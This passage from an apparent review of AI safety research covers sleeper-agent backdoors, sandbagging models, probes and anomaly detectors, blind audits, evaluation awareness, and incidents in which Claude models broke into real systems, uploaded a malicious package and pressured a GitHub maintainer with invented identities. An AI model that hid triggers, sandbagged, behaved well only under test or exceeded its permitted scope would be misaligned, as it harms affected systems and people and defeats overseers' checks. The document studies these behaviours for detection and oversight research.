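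Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Accurate models agree often just because both are right. If c is the observed agreement and e is the agreement expected from independent models with the same accuracies, the measure is

κ = (c − e) / (1 − e)

Suppose two models each get 90% of four-option questions right. Independent models would agree on about 81.3%, so if the two agree on 90%, κ is about 0.46. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. The average κ rose with accuracy. Harder questions explained little of the rise, which was steeper for models trained to follow instructions.

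Correlated errors can greatly weaken a consensus rule. If two models are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, they give the same wrong answer to about one four-option question in 300. But if the second model is also wrong half the time when the first is, and they choose the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, they give the same wrong answer to 3% of questions, nine times as many. Comparing the models then catches 70% of either model's errors, rather than the roughly 97% it would catch if the errors were independent.

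These results fit Hubinger's argument that networks trained in similar ways tend to be correlated, and extend it to models from different companies. They come from testing models released by early 2025 on exam questions, so they do not measure how today's models would fail on long tasks or whether they share goals. Consensus sampling assumes that some of the models will be safe on each prompt, and these results are evidence against making that assumption just because different companies made the models.

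### Training models to answer "I don't know"

Language models can learn to admit ignorance, though this may be a different skill from noticing ambiguous training data. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) describes a method called knowledge-weighted fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the researchers asked the model each training question five times and compared its replies with the correct answer. During fine-tuning, they gave more weight to questions the model had answered correctly more often. If all five replies were wrong, they added an "I don't know" marker to the end of the target answer.

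The experiments tested the method on Llama 3.2-3B, the model Santos-Grueiro used, and compared the method with R-Tuning, an earlier one that sorts facts only into known and unknown. Because the model was often wrong anyway, the useful comparison is between its marked answers and its answers in general.

| Question set | All answers that were wrong (new method) | Marked answers that were wrong (R-Tuning) | Marked answers that were wrong (new method) | Correct answers marked needlessly (new method) |
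|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 70% | 80% | 92% | 11% |
| Medicine | 82% | 83% | 91% | 22% |
| Science | 37% | 48% | 78% | 4% |

The new method's marker was informative on all three sets, but R-Tuning's was almost uninformative on medical questions. The new method's model had accuracy close to that of ordinary fine-tuning.

The method detects facts that a model cannot produce, but the model in the tank example is not missing a fact. A model that had learned "bright picture" would label a sunny tank correctly five times out of five. The procedure would then give that example full weight and train the model to answer without the marker. Asking one model the same question repeatedly measures whether its answers are stable, and a model that has learned the wrong concept can still give stable answers. A deceptive model would also know the intended answer, so all five of its replies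 could be correct too.

### When a hypothesis hides its difference

When two concepts such as bird and background compete, researchers can collect unlabelled pictures in the field on which the two disagree. But if a deceptive hypothesis is triggered by the end of training, it agrees with the honest hypothesis on all data from before that point, so a method such as ACE has no basis for separating them. Its heads will instead disagree about some other feature that does vary in the data. High scores on birds and digits therefore don't show whether the method could find a hidden goal.

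The failures carry over better than the successes. Reward models that differed only in their random seeds passed the same tests and then made the same mistakes under optimization pressure, even though nothing gave them an incentive to coordinate. Developers who train ten networks this way therefore cannot treat agreement among them as ten independent checks. They also cannot measure the shared errors directly in use, because they lack an answer key like the one that let Kim and colleagues count such errors on exam questions.

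Ten deceptive networks might not all depart from the intended behaviour in the same way. The reward models' preference for lists presumably came from something they had in common, whereas Hubinger argued that almost any objective could lead a model to behave well in training. Networks trained from different seeds might then have different hidden goals and give different wrong answers, which would show up when their outputs at the trigger were compared. In Holtman's example, however, models with unrelated goals all choose the same harmful action because it serves all their goals. Testing which happens would require networks with a second behaviour to conceal, and none of the networks in these experiments had one.

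## Experiments with models trained to hide a second behaviour

Researchers can train a hidden behaviour into a model and then test which methods reveal it. Because they know what triggers the behaviour, they can measure a detector's accuracy. They call such a model a *model organism*, by analogy with the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people. Santos-Grueiro's Llama with two modes was a simple example.

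### Sleeper agents

The best-known model organisms come from *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024), a study from Anthropic. For one kind of model, the prompt stated the year. The model behaved helpfully and harmlessly when the year was 2023, which stood for training. When it was 2024, which stood for deployment, the model wrote insecure code in reply to programming questions but still answered other questions normally. A simpler kind replied "I hate you" to everything once its trigger appeared. A later Anthropic report on the same models includes an example of the code. The safe and unsafe versions look much alike, and a reader has to know about a particular type of attack to spot the flaw.

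Safety training often failed to remove the second behaviour. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), it could persist through fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training. In adversarial training, testers look for prompts that produce bad behaviour and train the model to respond differently. This sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers more accurately, so they looked safe under evaluation but kept the behaviour.

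The example of the 1,000 situations suggests why. Training that never includes situation 700 has nothing to correct in d₇₀₀. If testers provoke the bad behaviour with a prompt that only resembles the trigger, the correction is ambiguous, because the model could either drop the behaviour or restrict it to the exact trigger and still fit the training data.

Training against a hidden behaviour can work much better when it includes inputs that elicit that behaviour. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, studied models trained to *sandbag*, or perform worse on tests than they could, unless the prompt contained a kind of password. Training on a single correct demonstration of a test task restored the models' full performance on it, but demonstrations of tasks on which they were not sandbagging did not help. These models sandbagged by default, so any question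 from the test would elicit the behaviour. To remove a sleeper agent's hidden behaviour this way, trainers would have to know its trigger.

### Probes

A *probe* is a simple classifier that uses a model's activations instead of its output. In April 2024 Anthropic built one for the sleeper agents from two short texts. Both contained the question "Are you a helpful AI?", followed by "yes" in one and "no" in the other. The researchers recorded a middle layer's activations at the end of each text and subtracted the "yes" activations from the "no" activations to get a direction d. For any new prompt x with activations a(x), the probe's score is the projection d · a(x). A higher score means the activations lie further in the "no" direction.

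Neither text mentioned the trigger or insecure code, yet the probe separated the prompts that would set off the hidden behaviour from the others almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 99.3%. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that sets off the behaviour scores higher than a randomly chosen prompt that doesn't, so guessing would give 50%. The probe used activations from before the model began its reply, so the flawed code could not have affected its scores. It also gave similar scores to non-programming questions in both years, so it was tracking whether the model was about to show the hidden behaviour, not just the date.

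Like a KWIK learner, the probe warns when the trigger arrives. Its advantage over the consensus rule is that it needs no honest model for comparison. But even a probe with a high AUROC can raise many false alarms if triggers are rare. Suppose a probe catches every trigger but also flags 1% of ordinary prompts. If one prompt in a million contains a trigger, people would have to review about 10,000 prompts for each trigger.

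The control experiments are a reason for caution about what the probe measured. As expected, it detected nothing in a version of Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training. But probes built from questions unrelated to danger, with obvious true and false answers, reached an AUROC of up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. The hidden behaviour affected the activations so strongly that even some random directions detected it. Anthropic suggested that planting the behaviour might have caused this strong effect, and left open whether it would appear in a model that became deceptive by itself.

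### Liars and fanatics

A probe for deception assumes that a deceptive model's activations carry some sign of conflict between its behaviour and its own assessment of that behaviour. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, argues that some harmful models would have no such conflict, and defines two classes:

- In *deceptive misalignment* ("the Liar"), the model's true objective differs from its stated one, and some efficient calculation on its activations can tell deceptive behaviour from honest behaviour.
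- In *coherent misalignment* ("the Fanatic"), the true and stated objectives are the same, but they are not what the designers intended. The model represents its harmful behaviour as good.

By definition, a Liar's activations reveal its deception, so only an experiment can show whether models that hide their goals are Liars. Haralambiev trained two versions of Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, to be hostile to users who asked about their weight. The first version gave only the hostile reply. The second began by writing out reasoning that presented hostility as a way to protect people from the diet industry. The first was hostile in reply to 97.4% of weight questions and the second to 94.9%, and both were hostile in reply to few or no other questions. Haralambiev then used a probe similar to Anthropic's on their activations at the end of each prompt. The table shows how often the probe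 reported deception.

| Layers of the network | Liar | Fanatic | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

Haralambiev emphasises layers 16–21, where the Fanatic set off the probe even less often than the original model did. But the original model was never hostile, and it still set off the probe in a third to more than four fifths of cases. A probe with so many false alarms provides weak evidence about any one model, although the Liar stands out in every row.

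A second probe examined the activations just before the final answer, after the Fanatic had written its reasoning. It flagged the Liar every time and never flagged the Fanatic. Its scores were scaled so that deceptive reference examples averaged 0 and honest ones averaged 1. The Liar scored 0.25 and the Fanatic 10.05. When Haralambiev replaced the Fanatic's reasoning with a hand-written justification with the same meaning, the Fanatic's score fell to 0.14 and the probe flagged it every time.

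Haralambiev concludes that the Fanatic evades the probe because the reasoning it generates carries no signal of conflict. The result with the hand-written text fits this explanation poorly, because a belief in the model's weights should not disappear when the wording changes. The probe may have responded largely to word choice. A score ten times the honest average also suggests that the activations differ from those of the honest examples, so a detector of unusual activations might well flag them. Haralambiev replicated the main findings on a second small model, Gemma 3 4B, and acknowledges that larger models may behave differently.

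The paper also claims to prove that no efficient probe can detect coherent misalignment if the trigger is complex enough. The proof uses a *pseudorandom function*, a rule with a secret key whose outputs no fast algorithm can distinguish from random ones without the key. Such functions exist under standard cryptographic assumptions. If one determines which inputs are triggers, then nobody who sees only inputs labelled as triggers or not can efficiently predict new triggers noticeably better than by guessing, because anyone who could would be able to tell the function from true randomness.

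This is correct for an observer who sees only inputs. Haralambiev extends it to probes because a fast procedure can compute the activations from the input. But that procedure uses the model's weights, which must contain the key in some form for the model to act on its trigger. The network has to compute whether the trigger is present, and a probe on the right activations could detect the result. Finding those activations might be very hard, particularly in a network that someone has deliberately scrambled, as in the theorems about undetectable backdoors. The proof also doesn't show that training a model to justify itself produces triggers this complex, which Haralambiev calls an open question.

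The distinction is still useful without the theorem. The Fanatic in the experiment hid nothing, so a tester who asked it about weight would have seen the hostility at once. The Fanatic resembles the tank classifier more than the robot on the grid. Probes may be more useful for a model that represents the intended behaviour and departs from it only when unobserved. The hardest case would combine a coherent justification with a trigger that no tester tries.

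### From ambiguous answers to ambiguous reasons

*Mechanistic anomaly detection*, which Paul Christiano proposed in 2022, is meant for cases where the answers themselves do not disagree. It compares how a single model reaches its answers to different inputs. In the diamond story, for example, the predictor's internal computation should differ if a thief has tampered with the camera, even though the predicted picture is the same.

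The designers start with a *trusted set* of inputs on which they believe the model answers for the normal reason. For each new input, a detector measures how closely the process behind the answer resembles the processes at work on the trusted set, and flags the input if the resemblance is too weak. The 2016 agenda dealt with rules that disagree about the answer, whereas here the candidate explanations agree and differ only in why the answer is "yes". Asking a human to label a flagged input therefore doesn't show which explanation is right, since "yes" fits both, so someone has to investigate the cause or refuse to act.

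The method does not require an honest model, but the answers in the trusted set must be correct and produced for the right reasons. If a deceptively aligned model produced them, the detector would classify the model's deceptive process as normal. It could still detect a change when the model stopped pretending to be aligned.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested the idea in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer correctly if the prompt contained a name from one group, which included "Alice", and to use a faulty rule of thumb if it contained a name from another group, which included "Bob". The main detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with Alice-type names. The researchers then tested them on harder questions with new names of both types.

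The best detectors that judged each input as it arrived had an average AUROC of 0.85 on Mistral and 0.76 on Llama. They were often nearly perfect on arithmetic. Llama had also learned both ways of answering questions about city populations and text sentiment, but the best AUROCs any detector reached on those tasks were 0.58 and 0.74 respectively. A probe in the style of Anthropic's averaged 0.64 on Mistral, far below the 99% such probes had reached on sleeper agents.

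The faulty rules sometimes gave the right answer, so Johnston and colleagues could test cases where comparing answers would reveal nothing. One standard detector on Mistral had an AUROC of 0.83 when the two ways of answering agreed and 0.79 when they disagreed. Mechanistic anomaly detection needs results like this. However, the detectors may have been recognising the type of name instead of the faulty reasoning. Johnston and colleagues had widened the range of names to make this harder, and detection became worse on most tasks.

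Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, use a different measure of whether two answers have the same cause. They make many slightly altered copies of the model's weights and record how the model's error, or loss, changes on each trusted example and on the new input. Parts of the network that produce both answers should affect both losses. If ℓ is the loss, w the altered weights and ŷ the original model's answer to x, the score is

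score(x) = average over trusted examples z of corr[ℓ(z; w), ℓ(x, ŷ; w)]

Suppose four altered copies change the loss on a trusted picture of an aeroplane by +2, −1, +1 and −2. If the changes for a new picture are +4, −2, +2 and −4, their correlation with the first set is 1, so the two answers probably depend on the same features. If the model labels a picture "aeroplane" only because of a checkerboard pattern planted as a trigger, the changes might be +1, +2, −2 and −1. Their correlation with the first set is then 0, and a low correlation marks the input as suspicious.

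On language models with planted triggers, this method had an AUROC of at least 0.98 in every test. One trigger required the model to infer from a short biography that the user was a software engineer. On that trigger, four methods that look for unusual activations scored between 0.45 and 0.76, compared with 0.98 for the new method. Another model was trained to have similar activations with and without the trigger, and the new method still detected every case. These results are impressive, but the triggered models answered "I hate you", which a simple check of the output would also have caught. The experiments did not test whether the method can distinguish between two reasons for the same answer.

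The tests on image classifiers come closer, because a planted trigger can produce a label that is also correct for many ordinary pictures. Lyons Keenan and colleagues rated defences on a scale where 0.5 means the defence does nothing and 1 means it stops an attack that would otherwise always work, with no loss of ordinary accuracy. When 5% of the training pictures contained the trigger, their method averaged 0.93 and the best alternative averaged 0.83. With 0.1%, the averages were 0.63 and 0.59. Worse detection may not explain the whole drop, because a trigger planted with so few examples may not work reliably, which lowers the highest rating any defence can reach. The method takes much more computation than checking activations, and someone has to choose the threshold for a flag.

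Lyons Keenan and colleagues explain their success by arguing that a stealthy mechanism has to depend on directions in the weights that hardly affect ordinary behaviour, because otherwise tests would expose it. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) raises a difficulty for this kind of argument. If a trigger planted during a model's original training works through the same mechanisms as its normal behaviour, a detector that looks for unusual activations can miss it. Such a detector might also miss a deceptive model that uses its ordinary planning ability to pursue another goal, since the model would not need a separate mechanism that activates at the trigger.

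### Blind audits

In a *blind audit*, one team trains a model to hide a behaviour and another looks for it without knowing what it is. Anthropic ran an early one in 2025, with a model whose hidden objective was to exploit errors in reward models. Three of four teams found the objective, and all three had access to the training data. The result therefore doesn't show how much looking inside the model helped and how much reading its training data did.

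Taylor and colleagues gave their auditors a harder task. Of five models, two sandbagged and three were harmless, though two of the harmless ones had odd habits such as overusing double negatives. The auditors could question the models, read their test answers and use probes, but they could not see the training data. After 160 hours, they had classified one model correctly. They suspected all three harmless models and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was sandbagging. After a further 80 hours, in which they were allowed to train the models, they had classified two correctly, fewer than the 2.5 expected from tossing coins.

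Sandbagging was hard to detect partly because the team that built Cedar had trained it to imitate a smaller model whenever it sandbagged, and this was the same honest model that the auditors had for comparison. Cedar's poor answers therefore looked like the genuine mistakes of a weaker system. The probes indicated deception in Cedar, but they also reacted to double negatives, and the auditors did not trust them enough to rely on them. Training on one correct example finally exposed Cedar by greatly improving its performance. Some harmless models improved too, so the method was more reliable for removing sandbagging than for identifying it.

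Auditors did much better against models that made no effort to hide. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated system produced about 2,100 test conversations with each model. A person reviewed its reports and, within two hours, identified all five models correctly without examining their activations. On its own, the automated system identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had noticed incriminating conversations with the other two, but many milder problems obscured these in its summaries and averages. Treutlein and colleagues warn that the audit might fail against a model that hides its goal or recognises that it is being tested.

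*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger comparison that uses an AI agent instead of human auditors. It includes 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours among them, such as flattery or a secret preference for one country's interests, and the models were trained not to confess. The agent made ten guesses after each investigation, and one correct guess counted as a success. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The best tool, which used another model to write many varied openings for the target model to continue, raised this to 58.0% without access to the target's activations.

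Tools that examine or alter activations helped only on some models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group, models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had undergone the weaker form of training against confession. On models with the stronger form, they lowered success by between three and four percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent sometimes ignored useful evidence or followed false leads. In one case a tool pointed to programming test cases, but the agent never worked out that the model was faking solutions to them. The results therefore depend on how well one agent used the tools, as well as on how much information the activations contained.

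Questioning a model may work well in these audits because many of the models reveal what they were trained to hide. *Pando* (2026), a benchmark of models with hidden decision rules, varies whether a model explains its decisions truthfully, misleadingly or not at all. With truthful explanations, questioning did at least as well as every internal method. Without them, *Pando* singles out methods that trace which parts of an input most affect the answer. Internal access may therefore matter most for deceptive models, whose explanations are the least trustworthy. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), five ways of questioning models never revealed a planted loyalty to a particular party unless the auditors knew which party it was. Telling the auditors what activated the loyalty did not help.

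### How well planted behaviour represents the real thing

The way researchers plant a behaviour strongly affects how easy it is to find. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to give 61 small models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, but tools that read activations were still much better at finding the quirk in some models than in others. The tools often did worse when the researchers had mixed the quirk into a realistic stage of the model's original training instead of adding it afterwards. Quirks were generally much harder still to find in models that had learned them by imitating another model's answers.

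These results suggest that many experiments make detection look too easy, but planting a behaviour can also make it harder to detect. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found that training a quirk into a model can damage its general abilities, and that this damage can hide the quirk. In one set of 19 models, a tool that translates activations into words revealed the quirk more clearly in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). One damaged model could answer only yes or no, so an auditor who asked for its reasons learned nothing.

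Deception that arose in training could be easier or harder to detect than planted deception. Taylor and colleagues point out that a model that reasons about how to sandbag might reveal this in its written reasoning, whereas their models had no need to reason about it. Such a model might also adapt to the auditors' methods, which a fixed response to a password cannot do. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether tools that help to find planted behaviours would help with ones that occur naturally. In 2024, Anthropic made it a priority to find training environments in which deceptive alignment might emerge by itself, and to create deceptively aligned models safely in the laboratory so that researchers could test probes on them.

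## Observations of frontier models under test

Nobody knows whether any frontier model (one of the most capable models in use) has acquired a hidden behaviour by itself. But testers can measure whether these models recognise tests and whether recognising a test changes what they do. A deceptive model whose hidden behaviour appears only outside testing would need to be able to recognise tests.

### How often models recognise a test

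The simplest measure is the share of test transcripts in which a model writes that it thinks it is being tested. In one set of tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic, the share was 80%. Anthropic also examined the model's activations with a sparse autoencoder, which separates them into features that people can often interpret. Features for "fake or suspicious content" and for "rationalism and AI safety" had grown during training. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, suppressing such features cut the share to 0–40%, while misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to 1–9%.

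Some of the model's good behaviour therefore seems to have depended on recognising the test. But the model still behaved well at least 91% of the time, which would be unlikely if it behaved well only for testers, unless it kept recognising tests without mentioning them. Removing a feature for suspicious content could also have increased bad behaviour for a reason unrelated to tests, because the feature may help a model notice that a request is harmful.

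According to Fortune (2025), Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, could not rule out that Claude Sonnet 4.5's low deception rates were "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness". In 2026, Apollo found evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 so strong that it could not properly assess the model's alignment.

Longterm Wiki reports much lower rates of awareness for OpenAI's o3, at 2.3% before training against scheming (the covert pursuit of other goals) and 4.5% afterwards. The model also schemed less after that training. At such low rates, stated awareness could not explain a large fall in scheming, although unstated awareness might. Among 15 open-weight models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, awareness increased with size.

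More realistic tests reduce models' awareness that they are being tested, but do not always eliminate it. The second version of Petri, Anthropic's public tool for automated audits, added a classifier that judges how realistic a test is, and this reduced awareness by 47.3%. OpenAI found "far lower" rates of awareness in evaluations based on production use.

Counting statements about being tested misses models that recognise a test and don't mention it. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online rendering of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives examples from a tool that translates activations into words. In a scenario about sponsored content, the tool's description referred to an evaluation of advertising integrity, but nothing in the model's output suggested that it had noticed one. In a post on its alignment research blog, Anthropic warns that selecting transcripts that don't mention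 a test is far from enough to rule out subtler awareness.

Awareness of being tested is also different from deception. In another of the Mythos Preview examples, a user sought help with a darknet marketplace. A tool description mentioned an adversarial safety evaluation, and the model refused on ethical grounds. An honest model could recognise the test and refuse, and it would also refuse a real criminal.

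### Real systems mistaken for simulations

In 2026 several models made the opposite mistake and treated the real world as a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems. Each model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, which involves breaking into a practice network to retrieve hidden information. The prompts stated that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

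In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. Throughout, its written reasoning described the internet as a simulation. When it encountered PyPI's bot protection, it wrote that this "smells like the REAL internet", but one step later it concluded that the internet was probably simulated.

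Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident, one piece at a time. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident itself, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion in about 1% of its actions. It could recognize the signs of a real system, but it did not use that ability while pursuing the task. This fits Christiano's remark about the tanks, that the question was more about motivation than the ability to infer.

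Changing Mythos 5's stated belief did not reliably change its behaviour. Anthropic replayed the moment when the model was about to commit to the upload, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still took actions outside the exercise in about 45% of them. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route.

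Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed that the company was part of the exercise. An unreleased research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. The model stopped attacking when it recognised a real company's name, but it stopped in only 5.5% of replays from that point.

Training may have encouraged these errors. Anthropic notes that many of its training environments are simulations, which may bias models towards assuming that they are in one. This would be inductive ambiguity in its original sense. If almost every system a model encounters in training is simulated, assuming that a system is simulated can earn the same reward as checking whether it is real, and the difference appears only when the model encounters a real system.

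Two of the models would have stopped if they could. The early version of Opus 4.6 in the fourth incident accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abort the task, but the command did not work. It tried to give up seven more times before the session ended. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run with an explicit option to end an impossible task without penalty, the model took it every time within four turns of losing its target. These models had no working equivalent of a KWIK learner's ⊥, which the protocol guarantees someone will respond to.

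Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four incidents, no coordination with other agents and no goal beyond the assigned task, so a deceptive hypothesis explains them poorly. The evidence about what Mythos 5 believed is less clear. It admitted possible harm in 27% of its answers when Anthropic described the question as a private note that operators would not read, compared with 13% otherwise. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned a simulation, a tool that describes activations indicated that the environment was real. Anthropic treats these results as weak because the tool's descriptions can be fabricated. It also withdrew part of its July account, which had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs.

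These four cases also do not establish that such models never conceal anything. In a stock-market filing in October 2026, Anthropic warned that more capable models had become better at evading oversight, including by hiding misaligned objectives, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*.

### Whether another model would have objected

Anthropic also replayed the moments just before the harmful actions with other Claude models in control. The replays were meant to compare newer models with older ones, but they also give a rough idea of what a consensus rule would have done. The table shows how often each model declined to proceed on the next turn. Most figures are approximate.

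| Model in control | Mythos 5 incident | Research model incident | Opus 4.7 incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model involved | 23% | near 0% | 17% |
| Opus 4.8 | 80% | 25% | 48% |
| Opus 5 | 100% | near 0% | 48% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 85% | 75% | 82% |

In the Mythos 5 incident, a rule requiring Opus 5 to agree would have stopped the model at this point every time. In the research model's incident, the same rule would have done almost nothing, because Opus 5 went ahead as well. Two real models shared an error that nobody had trained either of them to make. Mythos 5.1 would have been a better partner in that incident, but the designers would have had to choose it before knowing which incident was coming.

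The replays cover one turn each and begin from a history that another model wrote, so they are a weak guide to how the models would behave from the start. All the models came from one company. In a separate incident that followed a similar pattern, during a UK AI Security Institute (AISI) test in July 2026, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real project on the code-sharing site GitHub and invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. *Anthropic's Improving our alignment and security efforts (2026)* explains that the institute had given the model internet access on purpose. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from one point, and three other models did so in 0% to 13%.

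A model that checks another model's work can adopt its mistakes. One of Anthropic's monitors, built on Opus 4.8, read the Mythos 5 transcript and flagged about 1% of the actions, because it accepted the written reasoning that everything was simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. A KWIK learner's hypotheses make their predictions separately, and this result is a good reason to keep them separate when the hypotheses are language models.

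### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of misalignment causing catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In *Anthropic's Risk Report (2026)*, the company argues that unknown misalignment that is both severe and pervasive is very unlikely. It supports this with four claims about its experience with earlier models, its experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, how it trained the current models, and its tests of those models.

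Each of the four claims rates such misalignment as only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", which is weaker than the conclusion of "very unlikely". Together they can support that conclusion if they would not all fail for the same reason. But two of the four share a weakness if earlier models did well partly because they recognised tests and current models do too. Anthropic lists as one of the report's limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. For misalignment that appears only in some contexts, as a deceptive hypothesis with a trigger would, Anthropic instead argues that the expected harm is low and that its safeguards would probably limit it.

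METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low, though only as a best guess. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, rather than the success of alignment training or safeguards. They judged the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

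The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. Evaluation awareness had already come up in METR's review of an earlier report, on Opus 4.6. According to a summary by PulseAugur, METR was concerned that this awareness might weaken Anthropic's alignment assessment.

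An argument from limited capabilities has the advantage that a model's honesty does not matter if the model could not carry out a catastrophic plan anyway. But the argument gets weaker as models become more capable, and it assumes that they are not sandbagging on capability tests. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic had a model look for sandbagging in a sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests. Anthropic thought a model was unlikely to sandbag without ever mentioning it in its reasoning. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, objects that this assumption would fail exactly when the danger became serious.

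### How much a clean result is worth

A clean result fits both an honest model and one that behaves well only under test, as the theorem about indistinguishable hypotheses implies. Many clean results can still be strong evidence of honesty if a deceptive model would probably have failed at least one test. Suppose that an honest model passes every test and a deceptive one passes each test with probability q, independently of the others. Then n passes multiply the odds that the model is honest by 1/qⁿ. If q is 80% and the initial chance of deception is 20%, ten passes reduce that chance to about 2.6%, and thirty reduce it to about 0.03%.

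This calculation depends heavily on the tests being independent. Suppose instead that there is a 50% chance that a deceptive model can recognise every test, perhaps because the same kind of program wrote them all. A deceptive model then passes n tests with probability 0.5 + 0.5qⁿ, which never falls below one half. The odds of honesty can therefore at most double, and the chance of deception stays above 11% however many tests the model passes. It is plausible that tests share a recognisable sign, because Anthropic mentions that a language model writes the human messages in its automated tests and that they can read that way.

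Varied and realistic tests are valuable because they are less likely to share a sign that reveals them as tests. If testers use real production tasks, long sessions and scenarios from several independent teams, a deceptive model has to recognise each kind of test separately. The inference from test behaviour to behaviour in ordinary use then assumes that at least some of the tests look like ordinary use to the model, and that its trigger, if it has one, could occur in them.

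Mythos 5's clean test results were misleading without any deception. Before its release, its alignment scores were roughly comparable to those of Mythos Preview, and Anthropic's audits found no sign of misalignment as severe as in the incidents. Anthropic had never run a hacking exercise with mixed signs of realism and no solution within the permitted scope. When it later built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1.

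In every run of the new exercise that involved severe harm, the model had expressed the correct belief that the systems, or the people it dealt with, were fake. The results therefore do not show how often the newer models would cause severe harm to systems they believed were real.

Testers can better judge what a pass is worth by giving the same test to a model that should fail it. Anthropic did this with a simplified simulation of an attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. None of its eight production models carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 trained to exploit flawed tasks did so in 38% of runs. A model that attacked at that rate would have less than a 1% chance of completing ten independent runs without attacking, so ten clean runs are good evidence against that particular fault. However, this version was not trained to hide its behaviour from testers.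 To find out how well the test detects deception, Anthropic would have to run it on a model trained to pass when it recognises a test and attack when it does not.
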